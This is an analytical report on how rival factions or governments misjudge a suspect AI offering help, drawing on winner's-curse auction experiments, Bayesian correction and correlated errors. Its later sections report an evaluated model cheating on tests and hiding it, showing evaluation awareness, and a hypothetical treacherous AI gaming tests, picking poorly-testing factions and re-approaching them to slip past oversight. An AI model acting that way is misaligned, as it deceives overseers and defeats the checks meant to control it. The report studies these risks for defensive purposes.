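Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction But Don't Want the Prize*, ran 48 auctions with 419 business students at Boston University. The students bid for the value of jars of pennies, nickels or paper clips, each worth $8, unknown to them. They competed in groups of 4 to 26, and the student with the most accurate estimate in each auction won $2.

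On average, the students valued the jars at $5.13, well below their true value, but the average winning bid was $10.01, a loss of $2.01. The students' generally low estimates did not protect the winners, just as leaning toward caution did not protect the larger groups of factions in the previous section. If the students' estimates had been right on average, the winners would have lost $4.88.

The students did almost nothing to correct for selection. A student whose range of plausible values was a dollar wider bid only three cents less, and the number of rivals did not significantly affect bids. Bazerman and Samuelson calculated that bidders would have had to lower their bids by $3.61 for each extra dollar of uncertainty and by 18 cents for each extra rival to keep winners from doing worse. Those figures are rough, because the average winning bid depended heavily on a few greatly inflated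 ones. In 22 of the 48 auctions, the winning bid was below $8.

An economist could also object that the students were beginners who got no feedback between auctions. Kagel and Levin therefore ran long series of auctions in which bidders saw the results each time and left once they had gone bankrupt. The experimenters drew a secret value at random and gave each bidder a private estimate that might be off by up to a known amount in either direction. This makes it possible to calculate how far a winner should expect to be wrong. If *n* people bid and the largest possible error is *ε*, the highest estimate is too high by an average of

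*ε* × (*n* − 1) / (*n* + 1)

With a maximum error of $30, that is $18 with four bidders and $22.50 with seven.

In the first nine auctions with inexperienced bidders, the winner lost $2.57 on average, whereas correct bidding would have earned $1.90, and 40% of the participants went bankrupt. Of the highest bids, 82% exceeded the item's expected value given that the bidder held the highest estimate.

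Bidders with some experience made $4.32 per auction in groups of three or four, but the same people lost $0.54 per auction in groups of six or seven. (Thaler's earlier account gives the loss as $0.88.) The bidders had learned to cope with a few rivals, but they bid more aggressively against more rivals when they should have bid more cautiously. That is a bad sign for rival factions, since competition tempts them to accept.

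When the experimenters announced the lowest private estimate to everyone, sellers in the larger groups received $1.79 less per auction. Kagel and Levin think the announcement led the most optimistic bidders to correct their overestimates. For factions, the equivalent would be publishing the highest risk estimate.

One objection to these experiments was that bidders could not lose more than their starting balance, so reckless bids might have been sensible. The economists Lind and Plott repeated the auctions with participants who had a steady income from other auctions and had agreed to work off any debts by photocopying and running errands. The results were largely the same.

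Dyer, Kagel and Levin found that construction managers who bid for contracts for a living suffered the winner's curse in a laboratory auction as often as students did. They thought the managers had learned rules of thumb that worked in their own trade, but didn't understand the principle well enough to apply it elsewhere.

### The same mistake with no rivals

A bidder might go wrong by misjudging the other bidders. Charness and Levin (2009), in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, tested this by removing the other bidders. They started from a well-known exercise in which a buyer makes an offer for a company. The company is worth between 0 and 100 to its owner and 50% more to the buyer, but only the owner knows the exact value. He sells if the offer is at least what the company is worth to him.

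The best offer is zero, because every positive offer loses money on average. An offer of 60, for example, succeeds only if the company is worth 60 or less to its owner. Such companies are worth 30 on average, or 45 to the buyer, who loses 15. People typically offer between 50 and 75, reasoning that the company is worth 50 on average and so 75 to them. Thaler reports that only five of 69 business students learned to offer a dollar or less over 20 rounds with feedback.

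Charness and Levin replaced the owner with 100 cards face down on a computer screen, with values from 0 to 99. Participants named a bid and picked a card. If the bid was at least the card's value, they paid the bid and received one and a half times the value. Although nobody else was involved, average bids ranged from 29 to 39 across versions of the experiment.

The researchers then simplified the task further by making half of the cards worth 0 and half worth 99. The only sensible bids were now 0 and 99, and a bid of 99 gave an even chance of winning 49.5 or losing 99. Many people still bid 99. When other participants saw the same choices as lotteries, with the chances and payoffs written out, about 80% chose correctly. Charness and Levin concluded that people can recognize a bad gamble when they see it, but find it hard to reason about what they would learn from a future event, so they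 don't work out that their bid has created a bad gamble.

This closely matches the unilateralist's curse. A faction weighing an AI's offer has to suppose that its acceptance will matter, then work out what that implies about its estimate of the AI's trustworthiness. In the card task, people failed at that kind of step with nothing else to distract them.

### Theories of the mistake

In 2005 the economists Eyster and Rabin proposed a theory of this error called *cursed equilibrium*. A cursed player correctly predicts how often other people will take each action but underestimates how much those actions depend on what those people know.

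Chen, Eden and Wang (2021), in *Cursed yet Satisfied Agents*, illustrate the idea with a game. Alice and Bob each have a wallet containing between $0 and $100, all amounts equally likely, and each sees only their own. An auctioneer sells both wallets together to the higher bidder, who pays the loser's bid. Alice has $30, assumes Bob has $50 on average, and bids $80. If Bob reasons the same way, she wins only when he has less than $30. In those cases he has $15 and bids $65 on average, so she pays an average of $65 for wallets worth an average of $45. Eyster and Rabin measure this error with a parameter, *χ*, which is 0 for a player who fully accounts for the link between the other player's bid and wallet and 1 for a player who ignores it.

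A fully cursed faction would know how often its rivals refuse AIs but would treat their refusals as no evidence about this one. It would be ignoring strong evidence. In the running example, the chance that all ten rivals refuse is 38% if the true risk is 40%, but about 0.1% if it is 20%.

The card experiment doesn't fit this theory well, since cards have no private knowledge for a player to neglect. Eyster and Rabin suggest a looser reading in which people don't look for the connection. But Charness and Levin point out that even if the computer is treated as a player, a cursed bidder would bid zero when the cards are worth 0 or 99, and many participants did not.

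Another difficulty is that the theory's use of equilibrium assumes players know how others behave on average. Players usually learn this from experience, and experienced players have had plenty of chances to notice that they are losing money. *Cursed Rationalizability* (Cohen and Li, 2026) drops this assumption but keeps the cursed mistake. Its players work out what others might sensibly do by ruling out options step by step, but they make the mistake each time they evaluate their own options. Cohen and Li argue that this suits decisions people make once, such as buying a particular company or settling a lawsuit.

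Their introductory example is easy to restate in terms of factions. There is a 75% chance that an AI is trustworthy. An informed faction knows whether it is and accepts only if so. An uninformed faction gains 1 if both accept. If it accepts alone, it loses 1 when the AI is trustworthy and 5 when it isn't. Since the informed faction refuses only an untrustworthy AI, accepting is worth

0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 5 = −0.5

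to the uninformed faction, and it should refuse. A cursed faction also expects its rival to refuse a quarter of the time but fails to connect the refusal with the AI. It thinks that accepting alone would cost 2 on average (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5), so it values accepting at

0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.25

and goes ahead. It has predicted its rival's behavior perfectly, so thinking harder about the rival would not help.

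Cohen and Li show that their theory fits the direction of the results in several older experiments, including a version of the company exercise in which buyers bid too low under some conditions and too high under others. The theory is too new for anyone to have tested it much.

### From bidders to governments

The laboratory results make it doubtful that intelligence or professional experience would be enough to protect a government. Long practice at the same task did help. Kagel and Levin found that the most experienced bidders escaped the curse, and Charness and Levin cite a study in which experienced bidders did well in familiar roles but often badly in unfamiliar ones. A government answering its first offer from a suspect AI would have no such practice. It would also wait much longer for feedback than a bidder, who learns within the hour what the jar was worth.

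The experiments are much weaker evidence of how often governments would accept an AI. The participants were individuals playing for small sums, whereas a cabinet has advisers and time to deliberate. Bazerman and Samuelson expected teams that pooled their estimates to overbid less, but did not test this. Auctions also push bids upward because a bidder has to beat the others to get anything, while a faction can accept an AI without outbidding anyone. In these auctions the prize was worth the same to everyone, so a low bid could only reflect a low estimate or caution. But a government may refuse an AI because an ally has asked it to, and then its refusal is weak evidence of danger.

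Bazerman and Samuelson advised people in such situations to assume, before committing themselves, that they will win, and to ask whether they would learn anything new from winning. A faction can do this without anyone else's consent. The card experiment suggests that few will do it unprompted, and that an adviser would help more by writing out the resulting gamble, with its odds and payoffs, than by urging caution.

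## How one faction can correct its own estimate

A government that wants to set out the odds and stakes before accepting an AI's help needs an estimate of the AI's risk. Without talking to anyone, it can correct the raw estimate from its own tests, first for noise and then for what its rivals' refusals would imply about the risk. The second correction is still needed after the first.

### Moving the estimate toward a prior

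Shrinkage, which Smith and Winkler recommend against the optimizer's curse, starts from what the faction believed before it tested the AI. Suppose that the risks of AIs of this type average *m* and vary around that average with a standard deviation of *s*. The faction's test result, *x*, is the AI's true risk plus an error with a standard deviation of *e*. If the risks and the errors both follow normal distributions, the best estimate after the test is

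*m* + *w* × (*x* − *m*), where *w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

The weight *w* is close to 1 for a precise test and falls toward 0 as the test gets noisier, which moves the corrected estimate from the faction's raw estimate toward its prior, *m*. If the errors are spread as widely as the risks, *w* is one half, and the corrected estimate lies halfway between the raw estimate and the prior. If the errors are spread twice as widely as the risks, *w* is one fifth.

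In the running example, the errors have a standard deviation of 15 points. Suppose the true risks do too, and their prior mean is 20%, the same as the acceptance threshold. Shrinkage then turns a result of 10% into 15% and a result of 30% into 25%. Every result stays on the same side of the threshold, so no decision changes. Eleven factions still let in an AI with a true risk of 40% about 65% of the time, though the ones that accept it now have a higher estimate of its risk.

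If the prior is 40%, a faction accepts only when the average of its raw estimate *x* and 40% is below 20%, so *x* must be below zero. A negative estimate makes no sense as a probability, but it can be a test score if it means a result better than a perfectly safe AI would get on average. When the true risk is 40%, a single faction gets such a score about four times in a thousand, and the chance that at least one of eleven does is 4%. With a prior of 30%, *x* must be below 10%, and the chance that at least one faction gets a score that low is 22%.

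The protection comes almost entirely from the prior. If factions hold different priors, the most trusting one matters most. For example, if ten factions start from a 40% chance that the AI is untrustworthy and one starts from 20%, the chance that at least one accepts it is 13%, and most of that comes from the faction that starts from 20%.

For a new kind of AI, the prior is a guess. Readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post that recommends shrinkage, raised the same worry about priors in general. One found it unclear which prior to use. Another thought that the adjusted figures still rest on earlier guesses and might hide old mistakes. A third gave an example in which the correction clearly helps. Ten boxes contain gold coins, and each is labeled with an estimate of how many it holds. One label is reliable and reads 50. The other nine are very noisy, and the highest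 reads 60, but each of those nine boxes contains 45 coins. Someone who discounts the noisy labels takes the box marked 50 and gets more coins than someone who takes the box marked 60.

### Supposing that everyone else refused

If the rivals shared their evidence honestly, the problem would be much smaller. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that rational people with the same prior cannot disagree once their estimates are common knowledge. But rival factions are unlikely to have the same prior and have little reason to reveal their estimates.

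Bostrom and colleagues point out that a sufficiently rational agent can avoid the curse without communicating, just as a careful bidder avoids overpaying by assuming that the bid will win. A faction can do the same by *conditioning on being decisive*, which means judging the AI as if it already knew that every other faction had declined.

A faction should decide as if all the others will refuse, even though it doesn't know how they will answer. One acceptance is enough to let the AI in, so the faction's own answer matters only if all the others refuse. The same is true of a faction that the AI approaches first, because its acceptance matters only if the rest would have refused later.

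In the notation of the original model, *V* is the true value of the action, *x* is the agent's own estimate, and the *N* − 1 others act if their estimates exceed a threshold *T*. Write *f* for the height of the error curve and *F*, as before, for the probability that an error is smaller than a given amount. Then

*P*(*V* | *x*, all others declined) = *K* × *P*(*V*) × *f*(*x* − *V*) × *F*(*T* − *V*)^(*N* − 1)

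*P*(*V*) is the prior, *f*(*x* − *V*) measures how well *V* fits the agent's own estimate, and *F*(*T* − *V*) is the probability that one other agent would decline if the true value were *V*. The constant *K* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The last factor is small when *V* is high, because the other agents are unlikely to all decline a good action, and the power *N* − 1 makes it smaller with every additional agent.

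Bostrom and colleagues' 2013 working paper gives a slightly different formula, for the probability that an agent's estimate is the highest, whatever that estimate is. Among identical agents this probability is 1/*N* for every value of *V*, so the agent learns nothing about *V* from it alone. The agent also has to include its own estimate in the calculation.

If a faction's tests put the AI's risk at 13%, its prior is 20%, and both spreads are the usual 15 points, shrinkage raises its estimate to 16.5%, and it expects to gain 0.175*B* by accepting. If it assumes that one rival, which accepts anything below 20%, has refused, its estimate rises to 22%, which is over the threshold. If it assumes that ten such rivals have refused, its estimate is 37%, and accepting would lose 0.84*B* on average.

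### The best common threshold

A faction could get the same protection by fixing a stricter threshold in advance. Bostrom and colleagues calculated the best threshold for a group whose members all use the same one. In their example, the true value and the errors in the agents' estimates are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A lone agent should act whenever its estimate is above 0, but the best threshold rises to 0.54 with two agents and about 1 with four.

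In this example, the prior is exactly at the threshold, so shrinkage doesn't help. The factions estimate risk, and one point of value corresponds to 15 percentage points of risk below 20%. Each faction should therefore accept only if its raw estimate is below 12% when there are two factions, or below 5% when there are four.

The figure for two agents can be worked out by hand. Suppose both use the threshold *T* and one has an estimate of exactly *T*. If *T* is the best threshold, this agent should be indifferent between acting and declining, so the action should be worth zero on average, assuming the other agent has declined.

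1. The agent's estimate and the prior are equally reliable, so the agent expects a value of *T*/2, with a variance of 0.5.
2. The other agent's estimate is the true value plus an error with a variance of 1. The first agent therefore expects it to be *T*/2 as well, with a variance of 1.5.
3. The other agent declined, so its estimate was below *T*. That is *u* = *T*/(2√1.5) standard deviations above the expected figure. Write Φ(*u*) for the probability that a standard normal quantity is below *u*, and φ(*u*) for the height of the curve at *u*.
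4. Knowing that the other estimate was below *T* lowers its expected figure by √1.5 × φ(*u*)/Φ(*u*). Only a third of this reflects the true value, because 0.5 of the variance of 1.5 comes from the value and the rest from error.
5. The agent is indifferent when this loss cancels the value of *T*/2 that it started with. Since *T*/2 equals *u*√1.5, the condition is *u*√1.5 = (√1.5/3) × φ(*u*)/Φ(*u*), or

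*u*Φ(*u*) = φ(*u*)/3

At *u* = 0.22 the left side is 0.129 and the right side is 0.130, which is close enough. Multiplying 0.22 by 2√1.5 gives *T* = 0.54.

The average payoff for *N* agents with a common threshold *T* is the average of *V* × (1 − *F*(*T* − *V*)^*N*) over the prior. The table gives the results. "Naive" agents act whenever their own estimate is above 0, and agents who pool act on the average of all their estimates. Someone who knew the true value would get 0.399 on average.

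| Agents | Naive | Best common threshold | Payoff with that threshold | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.282 | 0 | 0.282 | 0.282 |
| 2 | 0.282 | 0.54 | 0.308 | 0.326 |
| 3 | 0.257 | 0.82 | 0.320 | 0.345 |
| 5 | 0.211 | 1.13 | 0.332 | 0.364 |
| 11 | 0.136 | 1.56 | 0.346 | 0.382 |

Two naive agents do exactly as well as one, because the good actions the second agent adds help as much as the bad ones it adds hurt. Beyond two, each extra naive agent makes the group worse off. If the agents use the right threshold, each extra agent makes the group better off, because someone in a large group is likely to get a very high estimate of an action that really is good. With five agents, the threshold achieves about four fifths of the gain from pooling their estimates, and it requires no communication.

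For eleven factions, the best threshold is a raw estimate of about −3%. At that threshold, an AI with a true risk of 40% gets in 2% of the time rather than 65%, while one with a true risk of 5% still gets in 98% of the time. The 2% and 98% figures are rough, because the normal curve used as the prior gives 9% of AIs a risk below zero.

### What the faction would have to know

Those results assume that every faction knows how many others the AI has approached. If eleven factions each believed that only one other was involved, they would use 0.54 and get 0.233, which is better than the naive 0.136 but far below 0.346. Conversely, two factions that each believed there were eleven would get 0.227, less than the 0.282 they would get by ignoring the problem.

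The AI knows how many factions it has approached, but it has a reason to tell each one that few others have heard the offer. Even an accurate count would mislead, since some factions would refuse for reasons unrelated to the danger. The faction should count only those that would accept if their tests came out well.

The faction also has to know how noisy its tests are. With a prior of 30% and a spread of 15 points, shrinkage alone sets the cut-off at 16% if the standard deviation of the errors is 10 points, at 10% if it is 15, and below zero if it is 25. A faction could have several teams test the AI separately and measure how much their results vary, but that would miss any errors the teams share.

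Bostrom and colleagues concede in a footnote that real agents are likely to have different priors and overlapping information, and to be unsure how many other agents there are. They write that their formula can account for this, but only as part of a far more complex model that needs several priors.

### When the others correct too

A faction that conditions on being decisive has to guess how its rivals decide. If the ten rivals in the earlier example had all been using the strict threshold for eleven factions, their refusals would be weaker evidence, and the faction's estimate would rise from 16.5% to 24% rather than 37%.

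The blog post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* uses a 1998 analysis of jury voting by Feddersen and Pesendorfer to examine what happens when every agent reasons about the others' inaction. Suppose an action seems good to an agent, but it reasons that if nobody else acts, they must all think the action bad, so it holds back. If the others reason the same way, they will all hold back whatever their evidence. The agent then learns nothing from their inaction and can trust its own judgment and act. But the others can reach the same conclusion, and the reasoning starts again.

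Each faction can correct for the curse by acting on favorable evidence only some of the time. Suppose that half of all suspect AIs are dangerous, that the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, and that each of eleven factions has a test that shows a green or a red light and is right 75% of the time. If every faction accepts on green, a dangerous AI gets in 96% of the time. The best balance between the two mistakes comes when each faction accepts on green with a probability of 20%. A dangerous AI then gets in 43% of the time, and all eleven factions refuse a safe one 17% of the time. With this correction, the chance of letting in a dangerous AI stays near 42% as the number of factions grows, rather than climbing toward 100%. According to the post, the curse has its full effect only when agents act naively on their own estimates.

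This is a modest success. The eleven factions make the wrong choice 30% of the time, whereas one faction deciding for everybody with one light would be wrong 25% of the time. The payoff table looks better because its agents have graded estimates and can choose to act only on exceptionally good ones, whereas every green light is equally strong evidence.

Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proved a general result about such balances for agents who want the same outcomes, are equally likely to see any given piece of evidence, and cannot communicate. Because the agents are identical, they all settle on the same strategy. If it is the best strategy they can share, it is also a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no agent can improve the outcome by departing from it alone. A faction that trusts its rivals to follow the best common threshold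 therefore has no reason to be more lenient or stricter than they are.

If the best strategy involves chance, the equilibrium is weak. One of the eleven factions could start accepting on every green light, and as long as the others kept to 20%, the expected result would be the same. The payoffs therefore give a faction no incentive to keep to 20% itself, but if all eleven accepted on every green light, a dangerous AI would again get in 96% of the time. The game also has bad equilibria, such as every faction accepting regardless of its tests, because then none can change the outcome by refusing.

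Armstrong also notes that agents could plausibly do better if someone assigned them different roles. In the example with green and red lights, letting one faction decide and having ten always refuse lowers the error rate from 30% to 25%. But the factions would have to agree on which one decides.

### One careful faction among careless ones

In the running example, suppose one of the eleven factions understands this and refuses, while the other ten still accept anything below 20%. The chance that the AI gets in falls from 65% to 62%, and the expected loss falls from 0.65*B* to 0.62*B*. If five factions refused, the chance would be 44%, and it would fall to 9% only if ten did.

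A careful agent can achieve more in a pair. If the other agent is naive and acts on any estimate above 0, the careful one should raise its own threshold to 0.84 on the scale of the payoff table, compared with 0.54 if both were careful. The threshold is higher because a naive agent declines only when its estimate is negative, so its refusal is stronger evidence against acting than a careful agent's would be. The pair then gets 0.299, compared with 0.282 when both are naive and 0.308 when both are careful, so one careful agent achieves about two thirds of the possible gain.

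The correction is worth making, but in a large group it mostly affects whether the faction making it is the one that lets the AI in, and has little effect on whether the AI gets in at all.

### Whether people make the correction

Bostrom and colleagues doubted that people could correct their estimates this way. They wrote that humans are at best approximations of rational Bayesian agents, with far less computing power, and that the value of a real decision is seldom a single, comparable number. They concluded that this way of lifting the curse "might typically be infeasible."

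Lewis, Allen and colleagues ran eight experiments on the curse itself, with 1,518 participants, in *It Only Takes One* (2024). Some presented scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges, and others were games that members of the public played for money. Everyone who could impose a risky event had the same goal but different information about whether the event would serve it.

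People often went ahead when their own information made the event look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad result, and sometimes held back from an event that looked desirable. The first tendency was usually stronger, so the groups imposed events too often. Reluctance to take the blame reduced the excess when only a few people could impose the event and they knew the stakes were high.

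A suspect AI that approached three governments would come close to those conditions, but one that approached several dozen would not. The participants were also reluctant because they feared blame, not because they conditioned on being decisive, and a government that could keep its acceptance secret might fear blame less.

*Unilateralist*, Baldava's simulation for a course on computer modeling, imitates one of these games. A prize is in box A or box B. The group opens A unless at least one member insists on B, and each member has a private clue that is between 51% and 100% reliable. Baldava fitted the simulation to the experimental data, and in it people insist on B when their clue is about 76% reliable in a group of three and 77% in a group of fifty. The best threshold in his version rises from 75% to 97% between those group sizes, and solving the game directly gives nearly the same figures.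 If the fit is right, people in small groups were about cautious enough, but they hardly adjusted as the group grew. This is second-hand evidence from rounded formulas, but it resembles the auctions in which bidders did not become more careful when they had more rivals.

The evidence on juries is more encouraging. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* cites a 2000 experiment by Guarnaschelli and colleagues in which individual jurors who needed a unanimous verdict took account of when their vote would matter. However, the theory predicted the juries' verdicts less well.

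Correcting one's own estimate matters less when other safeguards can stop a bad decision. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepted the argument but thought institutions already manage the problem in many fields. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch the danger. He thought individual correction was most important for small chances of disaster, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he named future AI as a case of all three. He added that where data are scarce, people rely on models, so their views diverge more and the curse gets worse.

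But the correction requires a prior, an estimate of the noise and a count of the rivals, and all three are hardest to get in those fields. A faction that has to guess how many rivals it has would do better to guess high. In the payoff table, two factions that each act as if there were eleven lose 0.081 compared with the best they could do, while eleven factions that each act as if they were alone lose 0.210.

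## When the factions share the same error

A strict threshold and the inference from ten rivals' refusals both assume that the factions' errors are independent. Real factions would have trouble keeping their errors independent because they would read the same report from the AI's developer, run similar tests and consult some of the same experts.

To see how a shared error affects the curse, we can split each faction's error into a part that is the same for all eleven and a part of its own. If the two parts are unrelated, their variances add up to the total variance, which is 15², or 225, in the running example. If half of that is shared, each part has a variance of 112.5 and a standard deviation of 10.6 points.

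Call the shared error *c*, and let it be negative when it makes the AI look safer than it is. For any given *c*, only the separate errors still vary, so the probabilities multiply as before, and all eleven factions refuse with probability

Φ((20 + *c*) / 10.6)^11

If the shared error *c* is zero, at least one faction accepts 28% of the time. This rises to 90% if *c* makes the AI look 10.6 points safer and falls to 2% if *c* makes it look 10.6 points more dangerous. The average over all values of *c* is 39%, compared with 65% when the errors are independent.

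| Share of the error variance in common | At least one of 11 accepts | A majority would accept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 0.02% |
| A quarter | 51% | 1% |
| Half | 39% | 4% |
| Three quarters | 28% | 7% |
| All | 9% | 9% |

Each faction's reliability is the same in every row, and the average number of acceptances is always one, but acceptances bunch together more as the factions share more of their error. When at least one faction accepts, the average number accepting is 1.5 if the errors are independent, about 2.5 if half the variance is shared, and eleven if all of it is. Shared error helps if a single host is enough to cause the whole loss. If the AI needs several hosts, as it does in the AI Futures Project's scenario, shared error may be worse.

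Shared errors also make the group's combined estimate less accurate. If half the variance is shared, the average of the eleven estimates has a standard deviation of 11.1 points rather than 4.5, slightly worse than the average of two independent estimates. Yet the eleven factions are about as likely to let the AI in as five independent ones.

Rivals' refusals are also weaker evidence of risk when the factions share errors. In the earlier example, a faction whose tests put the risk at 13% raised its estimate to 37% once it supposed that ten rivals had refused. If half the error variance is shared, the estimate should rise only to 29%. The refusals help correct errors specific to the faction's own tests, but they are weaker evidence of errors its rivals share. The faction should still refuse at 29%, so in this case wrongly assuming independence only makes its estimate too cautious.

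### A mistake that everybody makes

Now suppose the AI looks 25 points safer to every faction than it is, so the factions' estimates average 15% rather than 40%. Each faction still has a separate error with a standard deviation of 15 points. A lone faction accepts 63% of the time, and a majority would accept 82% of the time. All eleven refuse only about twice in 100,000 cases.

The remedies from earlier sections fail when the factions share the same error. The average of the eleven estimates would fall below the 20% threshold 87% of the time, so pooling does worse than letting one faction decide. Better tests of the same kind also make things worse, because they measure the same misleading appearance more precisely. If every faction cut its separate error from 15 points to 5, a faction deciding alone would accept 84% of the time. The strict threshold of about −3%, which kept out an AI with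 a 40% risk 98% of the time, would now let it in nearly three times out of four.

A footnote in Bostrom and colleagues' 2013 working paper cites a result that some correlation between voters does not harm majority voting. The 4% in the table, well below a lone faction's 9%, is consistent with that result. But Bostrom and colleagues expect voting to reduce bias only if individual biases are "at least partially independent," and a 25-point error shared by everyone does not meet that condition.

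If shared errors arose by chance and accounted for half the variance, the AI would look at least 25 points too safe less than once in a hundred cases. But a treacherous AI has an interest in producing this error, so that figure is reassuring only if the AI isn't trying to cause it.

### What outside judgments have in common

The evaluation of one model released in 2026 shows how much an outside assessment can depend on the developer. In June, the testing organization METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. Sol often cheated by exploiting flaws in the test or using methods the task ruled out. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

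The result depended on how METR treated the cheating. Counting it as failure, the usual method, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can measure reliably. Excluding the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

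These readings come from the same attempts by the same model, yet they differ by a factor of more than twenty. If eleven governments had each run the test and decided for themselves how to treat the cheating, they would have reached widely different conclusions, but if they had all relied on METR's report, they would have adopted its choice and any mistake in it.

METR nevertheless said it did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research, or that it met the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) put Sol below "High," a lower level on the same scale. The verdicts are compatible, but a government should not count them as independent findings, because METR's is partly based on OpenAI's test scores.

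METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR says that the review was meant to catch confidential material and that it led to no changes in METR's conclusions. It also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that drew on private information, and that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Even so, a verdict OpenAI disliked might have been harder to publish. This would push every faction that relied on the report in the same direction.

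Other links between assessments are looser. According to its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR has released Hawk, its platform for running large-scale tests, to other users, including at least one government unit. These users may run different tests, and outsiders can look for bugs because the code is open, but a flaw that nobody found would affect every user. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations in partnership with both OpenAI and Anthropic. METR assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. A faction choosing between the two companies' models could find that both reports came from METR.

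Governments also differ in how directly they can see a model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company showed the US government its plans and the models' capabilities before launch, and at the government's request first released the models only to a small group of trusted partners. Governments without early access would mainly have had published documents to go on until the wider launch in July. Those governments might therefore share errors that differ from those of the US government, which saw more.

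### When the AI knows it is being tested

Separate staff, computers and tests remove many sources of shared error, but every faction is still testing the same AI. If the AI can recognize tests and behave well during them, it will look safe to every faction, and repeating the tests won't average out the error.

METR observed that Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. This does not show that the awareness made Sol behave better, and its open cheating is hard to reconcile with a careful performance for evaluators. The evaluation also focused on Sol's capabilities rather than its goals. The finding matters mainly because a treacherous AI would need to be able to spot tests.

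OpenAI caught and reported that Sol sometimes cheated and concealed what it had done. This somewhat reassured METR, which thought that worse tendencies, such as systematically seeking power, would probably have come to light too. The argument is reasonable for a model this clumsy, but it becomes weaker as models improve. METR acknowledges this, saying it could become *more* worried if future models misbehave much less, because training may have taught them to avoid detection.

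A cleaner record could therefore mean that an AI is more trustworthy or that it is better at deception. METR thinks traditional tests before release cannot show which is true, and that an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out. A government that receives a copy of the AI from the AI itself has no such access, and neither do its rivals, so they could all make the same mistake for the same reason.

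### Using AI to judge AI

A government with too few experts would probably ask other AI systems to run the tests and read the results. Eleven governments might use eleven different models and assume that this made their judgments independent.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how different such models are by comparing the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. They measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Each question had three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time, but the actual models agreed 60% of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, whose questions had more possible answers, agreement was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

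Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did models built on the same architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their makers and architectures differed. Governments that each pick the best judge available may therefore end up with judges that share more errors than randomly chosen judges would.

Kim and colleagues also had some models grade others. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same one. This overrating was especially strong for models from the judge's own company. The judges underrated more accurate models, since a judge cannot give credit for a correct answer to a question it gets wrong itself.

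Another part of the same study has nearly the structure of the curse. The researchers simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants, so an applicant needs only one firm's yes to get an interview. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen AI model to rank real résumés, around 20% got none. Because the models' judgments were correlated, applicants were much less likely to get at least one yes, as in the table above. Some of that agreement must have been correct, because some applicants really are unsuitable, so the result does not isolate shared error.

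*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even closer match. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority did not always choose it. The comparison with the best model is a little unfair to voting, because identifying the best model requires an answer key, and a faction judging a suspect AI doesn't have one.

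Legal and general knowledge questions are very different from deciding whether an AI is treacherous, but the reasons for the overlap could still apply. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that safety research by AI agents will contain more correlated errors than human research, because the agents share weights, training methods and data. It adds that because such research is optimized for human approval, the remaining mistakes will tend to be those human reviewers are least likely to notice. The problem is worse in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where the model that helps Chinese researchers interpret the American test results is secretly Agent-4's ally.

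### Choosing whom to ask, and asking again

So far, this report has treated the AI as something for factions to measure. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each agent makes one estimate and one decision, and the action under consideration affects neither. An AI that wants to be let in can influence both in several ways.

The AI can choose which factions to approach. Suppose most factions' estimates have a standard deviation of 15 points, but a few factions have poor tests and a standard deviation of 25. If an AI with a 40% risk approaches three ordinary factions, at least one lets it in 25% of the time. If it approaches three with poor tests, the figure is 51%, though their estimates are no more optimistic on average. The AI would have to know which factions test badly, and it might learn much of this from the questions they ask.

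The AI can also approach the same factions again. If eleven factions assess it afresh each time, with independent errors, the chance that at least one accepts rises from 65% after one round to 88% after two and 96% after three. These figures exaggerate the danger, because a faction's second assessment will repeat many of the mistakes of its first. A fairer assumption is that half of a faction's error variance stays the same and half is new each time. The arithmetic is then the same as for eleven factions that share half their error, so a single faction approached eleven times has a 39% chance of accepting at least once.

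The AI gains from repeated visits because a refusal lasts only until the next visit, while an acceptance may be final. A faction can protect itself by averaging each new assessment with all the earlier ones. On the same assumptions, this lowers the chance that it accepts during eleven visits from 39% to between 12% and 15%, not much above the 9% for a single visit. A new government that discards its predecessor's assessments loses this protection.

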